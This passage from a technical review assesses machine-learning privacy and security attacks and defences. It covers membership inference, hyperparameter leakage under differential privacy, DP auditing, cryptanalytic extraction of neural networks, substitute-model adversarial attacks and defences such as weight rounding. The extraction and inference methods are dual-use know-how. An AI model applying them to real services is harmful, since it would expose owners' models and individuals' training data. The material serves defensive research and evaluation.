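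ImpMIA also took less time, at 12 to 16 hours on one GPU, compared with about 48 hours for the attacks that trained 256 shadow models with the target's real settings. Those attacks would take even longer if the attacker had to search for the settings first.

### How practical is the attack even with the right settings?

Membership inference is less reliable in practice than an FPR of 0.1 per cent suggests, because non-members usually far outnumber members. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* *of Membership Inference Attacks*, measure reliability by precision, the share of flagged records that really are members. If π is the share of members among the records the attacker tests, then

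$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1 - \pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

At LiRA's TPR of 8.4 per cent and FPR of 0.1 per cent, precision is 99 per cent if half of the records are members, 90 per cent if a tenth are, and 46 per cent if one in a hundred is. Poor settings can also lower precision. If a tenth of the records are members and poor settings reduce the TPR by three-quarters, as with ACC-LiRA, precision falls from 90 to 70 per cent. If poor settings leave the TPR unchanged but misplace the threshold so that the FPR rises to 0.5 per cent, precision falls to 65 per cent.

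The second problem can arise even when the settings are about right. Jebreel and Sánchez set LiRA's threshold using only the shadow models, as a real attacker would often have to, and found that the actual false positive rate differed from the intended one. When members made up a tenth of the records or less, precision was often well below the near-perfect values LiRA reached with a threshold set on the target's own data. The records LiRA flagged at very low false positive rates also changed considerably from one training run to the next, so an attacker might flag a record with one set of shadow models but not with another, even with identical settings.

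Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions. They require an attack to work on accurate models that do not overfit, to have a precision of at least 95 per cent when a tenth of the records are members, and to be within the attacker's resources. They add that an attacker can infer a person's other attributes with certainty only if the training data cover an entire population, in which case everyone's membership is already obvious.

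This standard is too strict for some kinds of harm. Being in the training data of a model for addiction treatment is sensitive in itself, as Jebreel and colleagues recognise, and an insurer or employer might act on a 90 per cent probability of membership. Their test of how much computation an attack needs is also crude. They rate any attack that trains two or more additional models as highly demanding, whatever the size of the models. By that measure LiRA is too demanding with or without the settings, so stealing them would make no difference. But when the owner has only retrained the last layer of a public model on a few hundred images, an attacker with one GPU may be able to train even 447 copies.

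## Can a hyperparameter value itself reveal training data?

Hyperparameter values tuned on private records depend on those records, so a stolen value could in principle reveal whether a particular record was in the data, even if the attacker never trains a shadow model. Researchers have produced this leak in a constructed example. The experiments on realistic models do not test the value by itself, so how much it reveals in practice is unknown.

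Suppose an owner compares λ = 0.1 with λ = 1 on 100 validation records. Both models classify 90 records correctly, and the owner breaks ties by choosing the smaller λ. Adding one record that only the λ = 1 model classifies correctly changes the choice to λ = 1. An attacker who steals this value and knows the other 100 records and the owner's procedure could repeat the search and infer that the extra record was included. If the λ = 0.1 model had been ahead by three records, the extra record would not have changed the choice, so the attacker could not have inferred its presence from λ.

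A single hyperparameter value can also convey little information. A choice among 16 values conveys at most four bits, while the small digit network has 79,510 weights. The value is therefore most useful to an attacker when the model itself leaks little, for example because the owner never released the model, or because the owner tuned it without DP but trained the final version with DP.

### An example with eight outliers

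Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, demonstrate the leak with a support vector machine that minimises the squared weights plus α times the hinge loss. A larger α means weaker regularisation, the opposite of λ. The training set has 40 artificial points in two clusters, each with a standard deviation of 1. On these points, raising α only reduced accuracy.

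Papernot and Steinke then added eight points at (7.9, −8.0) and labelled them negative, although that position is 1.9 units from the centre of the positive cluster and 4.6 from the centre of the negative one. The best α moved to about 8, so an attacker who learned that value could infer that the outliers were in the training set.

The example is very artificial. The eight outliers make up a sixth of the enlarged dataset, and the example does not show that a single outlier would have changed α. The search also picks the α with the best accuracy on the training set, whereas owners normally use held-out records. The attacker must also know which α the owner would have chosen without the outliers, which in practice could mean knowing the other 40 records. Papernot and Steinke present the example as a corner case, but they draw the practical lesson that when owners tune without DP and then train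 once with DP, as many do, the guarantee for that last run does not cover what the settings reveal.

### Why every tuning run counts

DP training usually uses differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise. An owner might run it ten times with different learning rates, each time with ε = 1, and publish the best model. All ten runs used the data, so ε = 1 is not a valid guarantee for the published model. The simplest accounting adds the ten ε values and gives ε = 10.

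Papernot and Steinke prove that the privacy loss can be as high as this even when nine of the ten models stay secret. Suppose each run produces either a good model or a bad one, and the presence of one record raises the probability of a bad model from 26.9 to 73.1 per cent, a factor of e, which is the most that ε = 1 allows. The best of ten models is bad only if all ten are bad. The probability of this is 4.4 per cent with the record and 0.0002 per cent without it, a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

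An attacker who sees a bad model can be so confident only because they know that ten runs failed. If the owner draws the number of runs at random and keeps it secret, a bad model may just mean that there were few runs. With a geometric distribution, in which each run has the same chance of being the last, and an average of ten runs, the probabilities of a bad model become 21.4 and 3.5 per cent, and the factor between them falls from 22,000 to 6.

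Liu and Talwar had already proved that if the number of runs is drawn from a geometric distribution, the total privacy loss is at most 3ε when δ = 0, however many runs the owner makes on average. Papernot and Steinke reduced this bound to 2ε with a logarithmic distribution, which makes a short search more likely. For DP-SGD, where δ is not zero, the privacy loss also grows slowly with the average number of runs. These results require every candidate to satisfy the same privacy guarantee, and the search must pick candidates at random instead of learning from earlier runs.

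The better guarantee comes with a less predictable search. With a logarithmic distribution and an average of 21 runs, there is a 21 per cent chance that the search stops after one run. In a test that tuned the learning rate of a digit classifier, Papernot and Steinke got the best balance of accuracy and privacy from a Poisson distribution, which keeps the number of runs closer to its average.

If a differential privacy guarantee accounts for the whole hyperparameter search, it covers the chosen settings as well as the model. The owner could then publish the learning rate, or an attacker could steal it, without revealing more about the training data than the stated ε allows.

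Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* that it is still common to tune hyperparameters exhaustively but count the privacy loss from only one training run. Some recent work is more careful. *DP-SAPF* (2026), which fine-tunes image generators, saves privacy budget by keeping default values for the settings it shares with earlier methods. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) estimates the extra privacy loss from its tuning and notes that fitting and selecting models can incur as little as two to three times the privacy loss of fitting one model.

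Other work tries to make the search cheaper:

- Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, tune on a random subset of the data and extrapolate the best values to the full set.
- *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (2025) lets candidates have different values of ε and charges roughly twice the ε of the one the owner releases.
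- *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) searches with proxy models and transfers the settings to the target by a rule that does not use the data. The owner still has to add the cost of the search to that of the final training.

*Privacy-Computation trade-offs in Private Repetition and Metaselection* (2024) proves that a general method that reliably finds a good candidate can reduce the multiple of ε only by making more runs.

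### The most an attacker can achieve

The limit that DP sets on membership inference holds whatever the attacker knows about the other records:

$$\text{TPR} \le \min\{e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta,\; 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \delta - \text{FPR})\}$$

With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and an FPR of 0.1 per cent, the first expression gives 0.27 per cent and the second 63 per cent. The smaller value applies, so an attacker can find at most 0.27 per cent of the members. If tuning raised ε to 3 and left δ unchanged, the limit would be 2.0 per cent, more than seven times the limit an owner would claim by reporting only the final run.

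At ε = 8 the formula allows a true positive rate of 99.97 per cent, so it barely limits an attack. Pradhan and colleagues obtain a tighter bound by combining all the pairs of ε and δ that an algorithm satisfies, but their attacks on models trained at ε = 8 fell far short of even that bound.

### Tuning on the training data or on other data

Pradhan and colleagues also tested whether tuning on the training data makes the final model easier to attack. In one version, the owner tuned the batch size and learning rate on the training data, using 70 per cent of the records to train and 30 per cent to validate in each of 20 trials. In the other, the owner tuned them on separate records from the same source. In both versions, the owner then trained the final model on the same training data. For models trained with DP, the owner also tuned the limit on the size of each gradient.

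The experiment covered five combinations of pretrained model and image dataset, each at three privacy levels (no DP, ε = 8 and ε = 1). The attacker used KL-LiRA and ACC-LiRA, the two attacks in which the attacker chooses the settings for the shadow models. Comparing the TPR at three false positive rates gave 90 comparisons in total.

In three of them, the TPR was higher after tuning on the training data and the p-value was below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of an increase at least this large if the choice of tuning data had no effect. Among 90 comparisons, chance alone would produce four or five such results on average, so Pradhan and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

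| Target, trained without DP on CIFAR-10 | FPR | Increase in TPR | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, last layer | 10% | 1.14 points | 0.0001 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, last layer | 0.1% | 2.66 points | 0.014 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, last layer and small additions | 1% | 1.44 points | 0.016 | 1.00 |

The three increases all came from ACC-LiRA, the weaker attack, and none was statistically significant after the correction. Against the vision transformer in the first row, KL-LiRA's true positive rate was 1.96 percentage points lower at the same false positive rate when the owner had tuned hyperparameters on the training data.

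For the models trained with DP, no p-value was below 0.05 even before the correction, and the TPR never differed by more than 0.3 points. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that current privacy bounds for tuning are probably loose, but acknowledge that they have not ruled out a leak. At ε = 1 their attacks did little better than random guessing, so they could easily have missed a small additional leak.

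The test does not settle what a stolen hyperparameter value reveals about the training data, because the owner did not release the hyperparameters and the attacker saw only the final model's answers. KL-LiRA uses the learning rate it finds to train shadow models, not as evidence about any record. The results are also averages over many records, which could hide a leak through the hyperparameters, since the support vector machine example suggests that such a leak would mainly affect outliers.

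A direct test would repeat the hyperparameter search many times with and without a record and compare how often the search chose each value. Suppose it chose a learning rate of 0.001 in 60 per cent of searches with the record and 55 per cent without it. Learning that the owner used 0.001 would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.09, compared with about 20 for the photograph in the earlier LiRA example. An unusual record could produce a much larger ratio, and several tuned settings together could reveal more than a single setting.

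### Auditing the whole search

An audit uses attacks to measure how much an algorithm leaks. Because ε limits an attack's TPR at a given FPR, an attack with a TPR of 10 per cent at an FPR of 1 per cent shows that ε must be at least 2.3, apart from sampling error. Xiang and colleagues audited the whole tuning process by repeatedly running a search with or without a chosen record. The attacker used the gradients and weights from every step of the winning run to guess whether the record was included. Each search made 21 runs of DP-SGD on average and tuned the learning rate, the number of steps and the limit on gradient size.

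The table shows the audited ε when the attacker could design the record's gradient to be as easy as possible to detect. The ranges cover different image datasets and two ways of guessing.

| ε of one run | Proven limit for the search | Normal data and selection | Attacker controls selection | Attacker controls selection, no other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 0.54–0.88 | 0.52–1.11 | 1.17–1.19 |
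| 2 | 3.59 | 0.99–1.41 | 0.91–1.19 | 2.09–2.36 |
| 4 | 6.79 | 1.91–2.13 | 1.74–1.99 | 4.28–4.68 |

With normal data and selection, the attacker extracted less information from the whole search than the guarantee for a single run allows. The attacker clearly exceeded that guarantee only when the training set contained just the designed record (last column). Accounting for only one run therefore gives an invalid formal guarantee, although the error may be small in practice. Controlling how the search picked the best model helped the attacker surprisingly little. Xiang and colleagues explain that the score depends on the record only through a model that DP already protects.

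They also proved tighter limits by describing the privacy of DP-SGD with a curve of possible error rates instead of one pair of ε and δ. For ε = 1 and an average of 100 runs, the limit fell from 2.65 to 2.06, while the strongest audit found 1.19. The gap may mean that the limit is still too high, or that a different selection rule would leak more. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) improves the accounting by using the full range of ε and δ pairs for each candidate.

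The attacker in this audit could see the gradients and weights, which is far more information than a stolen hyperparameter. Each update is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, so the attacker could have calculated the learning rate, but its guesses did not use that value. Every run in the search also used DP, so the results do not apply to an owner who tunes without DP.

Newer audits have mostly examined single training runs. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) audited models with a theoretical ε of 10 without using the final model's weights. They chose starting weights that made the record easier to detect, and measured an ε of 7.21 for digit classifiers and 6.95 for CIFAR-10 models. The same approach might test tuning more strongly in a black-box setting than Pradhan and colleagues' attacks.

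*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) warns that auditors often try several thresholds and report the best result, which can make a sound guarantee appear broken. This bias would matter most when an estimate only slightly exceeds the guarantee, such as 1.17 against a guarantee of 1. This excess is probably real, because Xiang and colleagues got the same figure from a simplified simulation with ten million repetitions.

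An attacker can also use hyperparameters to choose which model to target. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found that, at the same ε, the larger batches, higher learning rates and longer training that improve accuracy under DP also make models leak more in practice. An attacker who learned these settings for several models with the same ε could pick the one most likely to leak, although the settings alone would not reveal anything about a particular record.

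## Do recovered settings make a model easier to copy or to fool?

Knowing a model's architecture can help an attacker copy it or fool it, although a recent attack on small networks works out the architecture as it runs. There is very little evidence that recovered training settings, such as the optimiser or batch size, help with either.

### Copying a model by solving equations

Logistic regression is one of the easiest models to copy exactly. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant β and converts the total into a probability p. An attacker who receives p can reverse the conversion:

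$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta$$

Each query gives one linear equation, so copying a model with d features takes d + 1 queries. Suppose a model with two features returns 0.622 for the input (0, 0), 0.818 for (1, 0) and 0.182 for (0, 1). The left side of the equation is then 0.5, 1.5 and −1.5, so β is 0.5 and the weights are 1 and −2. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied logistic regression models this way with 41 queries on average. The copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested.

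The attacker has to know that the target is a logistic regression. A decision tree sorts records through a series of questions about their features. It does not calculate its confidence values from a weighted sum, so the same equations would give meaningless weights. For trees, Tramèr and colleagues needed a different attack that varies the features to find where the answer changes. Some services made the model type easy to find, such as BigML, which told users the model class and the chosen training settings. Amazon documented its model type only partly, so the researchers had to work it out first.

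λ does not appear in the equation. Two logistic regressions trained with different values of λ have different weights, but copying either one takes d + 1 queries. The optimiser and batch size don't appear either. They affect which weights training arrives at, and the attacker measures those weights directly.

An attacker does not always need to know the model's exact structure. Kernel logistic regression compares each input with a set of stored training records, and an attacker who assumes too many records can still find a correct solution by giving the extra ones zero weight. Assuming too few can still reveal information about the training data. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with 1,257 stored images as if it had only ten, the images they recovered resembled average digits from the training data.

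### Exact copies of neural networks

Because their equations are not linear, neural networks are harder to copy exactly. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) uses the fact that ReLU units output zero for negative inputs. As the network's input changes, its output follows a straight line until some unit switches on or off, which bends the line. The attack works out that unit's weights from the bend.

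If **x** is an input at which a first-layer unit with weights **a** is about to switch, the attacker moves a small distance ε in a direction **Δ** and the same distance the opposite way:

$$\frac{f(\mathbf{x} + \varepsilon\mathbf{\Delta}) + f(\mathbf{x} - \varepsilon\mathbf{\Delta}) - 2f(\mathbf{x})}{\varepsilon} = g\,|\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{\Delta}|$$

The constant g depends on the later layers. For a unit with weights (3, −1) and g = 2, the result is 6 in the direction (1, 0) and 2 in the direction (0, 1), so the first weight is three times the size of the second. In the direction (1, 1) the result is 4. It would be 8 if the weights had the same sign, so their signs must differ. A further step determines which weight is positive. The attacker then removes the effect of the first layer and repeats the process on the next.

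This attack copied a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) adapts it to targets that return only a label, and tests it on networks with up to 100,000 parameters.

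These attacks assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and the width of each. A bend in the output does not show which unit caused it, so the attacker collects many bends and groups those that give the same weights. Units in the current layer usually produce the largest groups, but units in deeper layers can produce groups too. The attacker therefore needs the layer's width to know how many groups to keep. If the layer has 100 units, they keep the 100 largest groups.

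### Finding the architecture during the attack

In September 2026, Shen, Chen and colleagues reported in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* that almost all exact attacks on neural networks still assumed the attacker knew the architecture, and showed how to drop this assumption for small networks. Their attacker guesses that a layer has one unit, then two, and so on, running part of the attack for each guess until the attacker can tell from the results that the guess is right.

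The attacker can check a guess at a layer's width in two ways. The first is to look at the weights recovered for the next layer. If a layer has 20 units and the attacker assumes 23, each list of weights for the next layer ends in three zeros, because three of the assumed units do not exist. The second is to test pairs of inputs for which the network should give equal outputs. The outputs match only once the guess reaches the true width.

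The table compares both versions with the 2020 attack, in which the attacker knows the architecture. The first column gives the number of inputs, units in each hidden layer and outputs in the network.

| Network | Architecture known | Unknown, equal outputs | Unknown, counting zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 17.3 s, 300,000 queries | 18.7 s, 280,000 queries | 34.5 s, 1.3 million queries |
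| 80-40-20-1 | 40.0 s, 690,000 queries | 58.6 s, 560,000 queries | 292.7 s, 3.2 million queries |

The last column understates what a full attack would require, because for these two networks Shen and colleagues supplied the correct signs of the weights instead of having the attack find them. Comparing the other two columns is fairer, but it still doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing the architecture. The newer attack needed fewer queries despite starting with less information, so the two attacks probably differ in other ways as well.

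For networks this small, stealing the architecture first would save the attacker at most a few minutes, far less time than building a metamodel takes. Shen and colleagues conclude that an owner cannot rely on a secret architecture to prevent exact copying.

That conclusion holds only for the kind of network tested. The attack works on fully connected ReLU networks and needs their raw output. The version based on equal outputs also fails if a layer is wider than the one before it. The largest network reported has 55,050 parameters, fewer than the small digit network in the first section, and extracting it took 44 minutes with one version and two and a half hours with the other. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the same problem for convolutional networks. An architecture obtained from a side channel would still be useful to an attacker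 who wanted an exact copy of a much larger network, but exact extraction has not yet been achieved on models of commercial size.

### Does a substitute need the same architecture?

Most attackers would settle for a substitute model that behaves like the target. The target's architecture matters less to them because the substitute can have different layers, or even be a different type of model.

Comparisons of matching and mismatching architectures are hard to combine. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 studies on copying image classifiers, about a dozen of which tried both the target's architecture and a different one. They state that using the target's architecture leads to higher transferability, the share of adversarial examples made for the substitute model that also fool the target, but they cite only one earlier study for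 this.

Oliynyk and colleagues explain that transferability scores from different studies are not comparable. In the 12 studies that report it, the largest permitted alteration to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, and larger alterations fool any model more easily. Only 18 of the 47 studies report whether the substitute started from pretrained weights, and only seven report this for the target. If a substitute shares both its architecture and its pretrained weights with the target, a high score could be due to either.

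To achieve high fidelity and accuracy, a substitute may only need to be powerful enough. In a 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues conclude from several studies that a substitute should be at least as deep or complex as the target. They also describe experiments on the language model BERT in which the substitute remained accurate despite having a different architecture. An attacker who follows this advice can choose a large model without knowing the target's exact number of layers.

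Researchers do not always give the copy the same architecture as the target. In the 47 studies, they most often copied a ResNet-34 with the shallower ResNet-18, which accounted for 16 combinations of model and dataset, compared with nine for a second ResNet-34. They may have chosen the smaller network only because it takes less computation to train. Still, its popularity suggests that a close relative of the target is often good enough, in which case the attacker needs to know at most the target's family of architectures.

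### Would the optimiser or batch size help?

The 2025 review sorts attackers into 24 groups by what they know, combining two cases for the architecture (the same as the target's or different), four for the data and three for the target's outputs. It does not group them by whether they know the optimiser, batch size or learning rate, and it does not treat these settings as affecting the strength of an attack. Someone may still have compared attackers with and without this knowledge.

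There is good reason to expect recovered settings to help little in copying a model. An attacker can measure fidelity without correct labels by setting aside some of the target's answers and checking how often the substitute agrees with them, so they can try several learning rates and keep the one that gives the best copy. The owner's learning rate may not even suit the substitute, since the owner trained on different data and on true labels instead of another model's answers. A stolen value could save a few trials as a starting point. Shadow models for membership inference, by contrast, have to imitate the target's training.

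One attack that uses a training choice targets reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. As the 2023 survey describes it, the attack first predicts the family of training algorithm from the target's sequence of actions, then trains a substitute to imitate the target. The survey's description does not compare this attack with one that skips the prediction, so it is unclear whether the prediction improved the copy. The family of training algorithm is also a much broader choice than a batch size or learning rate.

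### Fooling an image classifier

Oh and colleagues tested directly whether a recovered setting helps an attacker fool a model. Using the 19 ImageNet networks described earlier, they predicted the target's family, made adversarial examples for other networks in that family and tried them on the target. The table shows how often the target misclassified the images.

| What the attacker knows | Images made for | Misclassified |
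|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the architecture | Several families | 82.2% |
| The predicted family | That family | 85.7% |
| The true family | That family | 86.2% |
| Everything, including the weights | The target itself | 100% |

The predicted family therefore added 3.5 percentage points, and a perfect metamodel would have added only another half a point. Most of the difference between the first row and the last comes from having the weights, and better prediction of the family cannot make up for not having them.

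A breakdown by family shows that the benefit was very uneven. These figures come from a related test in which the attacker knew the true family:

| Target's family | Unaltered images | Made for several families | Made for the target's family |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 38% | 70% | 64% |
| VGG | 32% | 93% | 96% |
| VGG with batch normalisation | 28% | 93% | 95% |
| ResNet | 30% | 75% | 87% |
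| DenseNet | 29% | 80% | 90% |

Knowing the target's family helped considerably against ResNet and DenseNet, hardly at all against the two VGG families, and made the attack worse against SqueezeNet. The collection contained only two SqueezeNets, so when one was the target, the attacker had only the other to make images with. Images made for one network tend to exploit its peculiarities, and the other families evidently provided more useful variety.

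This test used 100 images. The average of the third column is 82.2 per cent, the same as the figure in the first table, so both tables probably use the same images. For a single target network, the overall gain of 3.5 points would mean three or four more misclassified images. That is about the same as the standard error, which is 3.6 points for a misclassification rate of about 85 per cent measured on 100 images. Averaging over many networks makes the result more reliable, but if every network was tested on the same images, it does not remove the error from the choice of images. The overall gain could easily have been two or five points with different images, and it would also change with the mix of network families. The gains of 12 points for ResNet and 10 for DenseNet are harder to attribute to chance.

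The rates also include images that the networks misclassified without any alteration, about 31 per cent of all images on average. If those images stayed misclassified, the attack fooled the networks on 74 per cent of the remaining images without knowledge of the family and 79 per cent with the predicted family.

An attacker who can query the target could instead make 20 adversarial images for each of the five families, submit all 100 and continue with the family that worked best. This takes as many queries as the smaller version of the metamodel attack and needs no metamodel. It also directly measures how well the images fool the target, so the attacker would notice a case like SqueezeNet, where images made for the target's own family are not the best choice. Oh and colleagues did not include this attacker in their comparison.

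### A larger gain from the full architecture

In *DeepSniffer*, Hu and colleagues reconstructed architectures from a GPU's memory traffic and report a much larger benefit. Their adversarial examples succeeded 75.9 per cent of the time with the extracted architecture, compared with 14.6 to 25.5 per cent without knowledge of the architecture.

Much of the difference comes from how the two experiments define success. Hu and colleagues ran a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. Oh and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. A perturbation that works across many architectures may be enough to make a model wrong, but making it give a chosen label requires the substitute to resemble the target much more closely.

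The easier task also left less room for improvement. In Oh and colleagues' test, the uninformed attacker failed 17.8 per cent of the time, and using the predicted family removed about a fifth of those failures. In Hu and colleagues' test, even the best uninformed attacker failed 74.5 per cent of the time, and using the extracted architecture removed about two-thirds of those failures. The benefit is therefore larger in Hu and colleagues' test, even after allowing for the different starting points. One likely reason is that they recovered the individual layers and their sizes, which specify a network much more closely than its family does. The gain also depends on which networks the uninformed attacker uses, and a better selection might have reduced it.

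Both gains come from architecture hyperparameters. Neither experiment used a recovered optimiser or batch size.

### Combining attacks

In an early experiment, Tramèr and colleagues showed that copying a model first can reduce the number of queries needed for another attack, model inversion. Model inversion reconstructs a typical input for a class, which for a face recognition model can be a recognisable picture of a person in the training data. Without access to the weights, an existing attack needed about 20,600 queries per face, or more than 800,000 for all 40 people the model could recognise. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries, about one-twentieth as many, and got equally good pictures by running the inversion on their copy.

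Copying the model first is worthwhile only if the attacker wants to recover several faces. Recovering two faces directly would take about 41,200 queries, about as many as copying the whole model. Stealing hyperparameters likewise reduces an attacker's total work only if it saves enough work on the later attack or the attacker can repeat that attack often enough. In the face example, the later attack took fewer queries because the attacker had a copy of the weights, and the attacker already knew the type of model.

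In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) more systematically studied combinations of four attacks: adversarial examples, membership inference, property inference (estimating a general fact about the training data, such as the ratio of men to women) and attribute inference (predicting a characteristic of one record that the model was not trained to predict). The table shows the accuracy of the four pairings they studied for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

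| Supporting attack | Main attack | Accuracy alone | Accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property inference | Attribute inference | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Adversarial examples | Membership inference | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Adversarial examples | Property inference | 89.0% | 96.0% |
| Property inference | Membership inference | 63.1% | 66.9% |

The supporting attack helps when it supplies information that the main attack lacks. In the second row, the attacker measures how much an image must change before the model misclassifies it, and this distance tends to differ between members and non-members. The gain in the first row is large partly because attribute inference alone did no better than guessing. The attacker's training examples were badly balanced, and the attacker used property inference to work out how to balance them. With another architecture, DenseNet-121, attribute inference alone was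 already 91.1 per cent accurate, and property inference raised this only to 92.9 per cent.

Adding a third attack to the chain improved accuracy only slightly. When Liu and colleagues used adversarial examples to improve property inference, and then used the result for attribute inference, accuracy on the ResNet-18 rose from 89.4 to 90.1 per cent. The other three-step chain, which ended in membership inference, improved on two steps by a similarly small amount.

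Hyperparameter inference is not one of the four attacks that Liu and colleagues consider. They also deliberately left out model stealing, because it turns a black-box target into a white-box one, which falls outside their definition of a combination. Recovering the batch size or optimiser does not make the target white-box, and would fit their scheme as preparation for an attack that trains shadow models.

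Liu and colleagues' experiments could not have measured the value of stolen settings, however, because the attacker already had the settings. They trained the shadow models by the same process as the targets, with the Adam optimiser, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.01. They note that much research on black-box attacks also assumes that the attacker knows the target's architecture. To measure what stolen settings add, a study would first have to withhold them from the attacker, as Oh and colleagues did with the architecture family.

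## Which defences have been proposed, and how well do they work?

Most proposed defences blur or withhold the information an attack uses, and several fail once the attacker accounts for them. Differential privacy is the main exception, but it protects the training records, not the hyperparameters.

### Rounding the weights

The formula for λ works because the weights lie at a minimum of the objective. Wang and Gong proposed rounding each weight before releasing the model, which moves the weights away from that minimum. In the ridge regression example, training with λ = 1 gives the weights (2, 1.5), and rounding to whole numbers changes them to (2, 2). The error on the second record then changes from −1.5 to −1, **b** becomes (−2, −1), and the formula returns 6/8, or 0.75, instead of 1.

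Rounding has little effect on honest users. When Wang and Gong rounded to one decimal place, prediction error and accuracy changed by less than 2 per cent in relative terms for every algorithm. The estimates of λ also got worse for every algorithm, but they often stayed accurate enough to be useful to an attacker. For the lasso, the relative error stayed below about 0.001, so an attacker would estimate a λ of 0.5 to within about 0.0005.

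Rounding weights to a fixed number of decimals also protects some models much more than others. Rounding to one decimal turns a weight of 0.04 into 0 but hardly changes a weight of 500. The size of the weights depends partly on units, since measuring a feature in metres instead of millimetres multiplies its weight by 1,000 in an unregularised model.

In these tests, rounding raised the error more for models with a squared (L2) penalty than for models with an absolute-value (L1) penalty. Wang and Gong explain this by the estimate's sensitivity to each weight, which they approximate as inversely proportional to the sum of the squared weights under an L2 penalty and to the number of non-zero weights under an L1 penalty. For ten weights of 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.1 and the number of non-zero weights is 10, so the same rounding error could shift the L2 estimate about 100 times as far, other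 things being equal.

The advantage depends on the weights being small. The earlier lasso example had λ = 8 and weights of (1.5, 0). Rounding 1.5 to 2 gives an estimate of 4 for λ, which is 50 per cent too low, while the ridge estimate was 25 per cent too low.

On the diabetes dataset, rounding to one decimal raised the relative error of the attacker's estimate by a factor of 10¹¹ for ridge regression and 10² for the lasso. These factors are a poor measure of how well either model is protected. Ridge regression has an exact solution, so the error before rounding was close to zero. An initial error of 10⁻¹³ would rise to 1 per cent, which still leaves the attacker with an excellent estimate, while one of 10⁻¹¹ would rise to 100 per cent and make the estimate useless. Wang and Gong rank defences by how much the error grows, and on that basis recommend L2 penalties for security. An owner choosing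 a penalty for security would need to know the final error.

The same caution applies to their comparison of loss functions. On the Madelon dataset, the error grew by a factor of 10⁵ for logistic regression, 10⁶ for a support vector machine with the squared hinge loss and 10² for one with the ordinary hinge loss. The error grew least with the ordinary hinge loss, probably because its slope for a given record is constant below the corner, so rounding changes **b** only if it moves a record across the corner.

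Rounding did not stop Train-Steal-Retrain, in which a customer steals λ from a model trained on a sample of the data to avoid paying for a full search. The method needs only a rough λ. For a support vector machine on the Bank data, rounding meant that the customer needed a sample of 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, which reduced the speed-up over the full search from 15 times to 6 times. The relative loss of accuracy was still only about 0.1 per cent.

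Wang and Gong tested rounding only against the original formula. An attacker who knows about the rounding could do better. The attack already requires the exact training data, so they could train a model for each candidate λ, round its weights the same way, and keep the candidates that reproduce the released weights. In the ridge example, the rounded weights (2, 2) are consistent with any λ from just above 0.2 to 1, but each additional weight can narrow this range. This takes many training runs, so it would not suit a customer who lacks the computing power to search for λ.

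Wang and Gong also suggest adding noise to the objective, which they leave to future work. If the noise adds a random list **n** to the gradient, the condition for a minimum becomes **b** + λ**a** + **n** = **0**, and the formula returns

$$\hat{\lambda} = \lambda + \frac{\mathbf{a}^T\mathbf{n}}{\mathbf{a}^T\mathbf{a}}$$

With **n** = (0.5, −0.5), the ridge example's weights change from (2, 1.5) to (1.9, 1.75), but the estimate of λ is 1.01 because the two noise terms nearly cancel. If both were 0.5, the estimate would be 1.30. In a model with thousands of weights, random noise terms would mostly cancel, so the owner would need more noise to hide λ, and that could harm the model's predictions.

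### Returning less information

A service can defend itself by returning labels instead of probabilities. This reduced the accuracy of Oh and colleagues' metamodel almost to chance when it used ordinary queries, but crafted queries recovered some of the lost accuracy. The protection also depends on what the attacker already knows. In Zhang and colleagues' metamodel attack on CIFAR-10 networks, an attacker who knew the optimiser and batch size identified the architecture 99.7 per cent of the time from probabilities and 98.1 per cent of the time from labels alone.

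When a service returns only labels, honest users lose useful confidence scores. A company that reads handwritten forms might have a clerk check every answer with a confidence below 90 per cent. Without the scores, it has to check all the answers or accept more mistakes.

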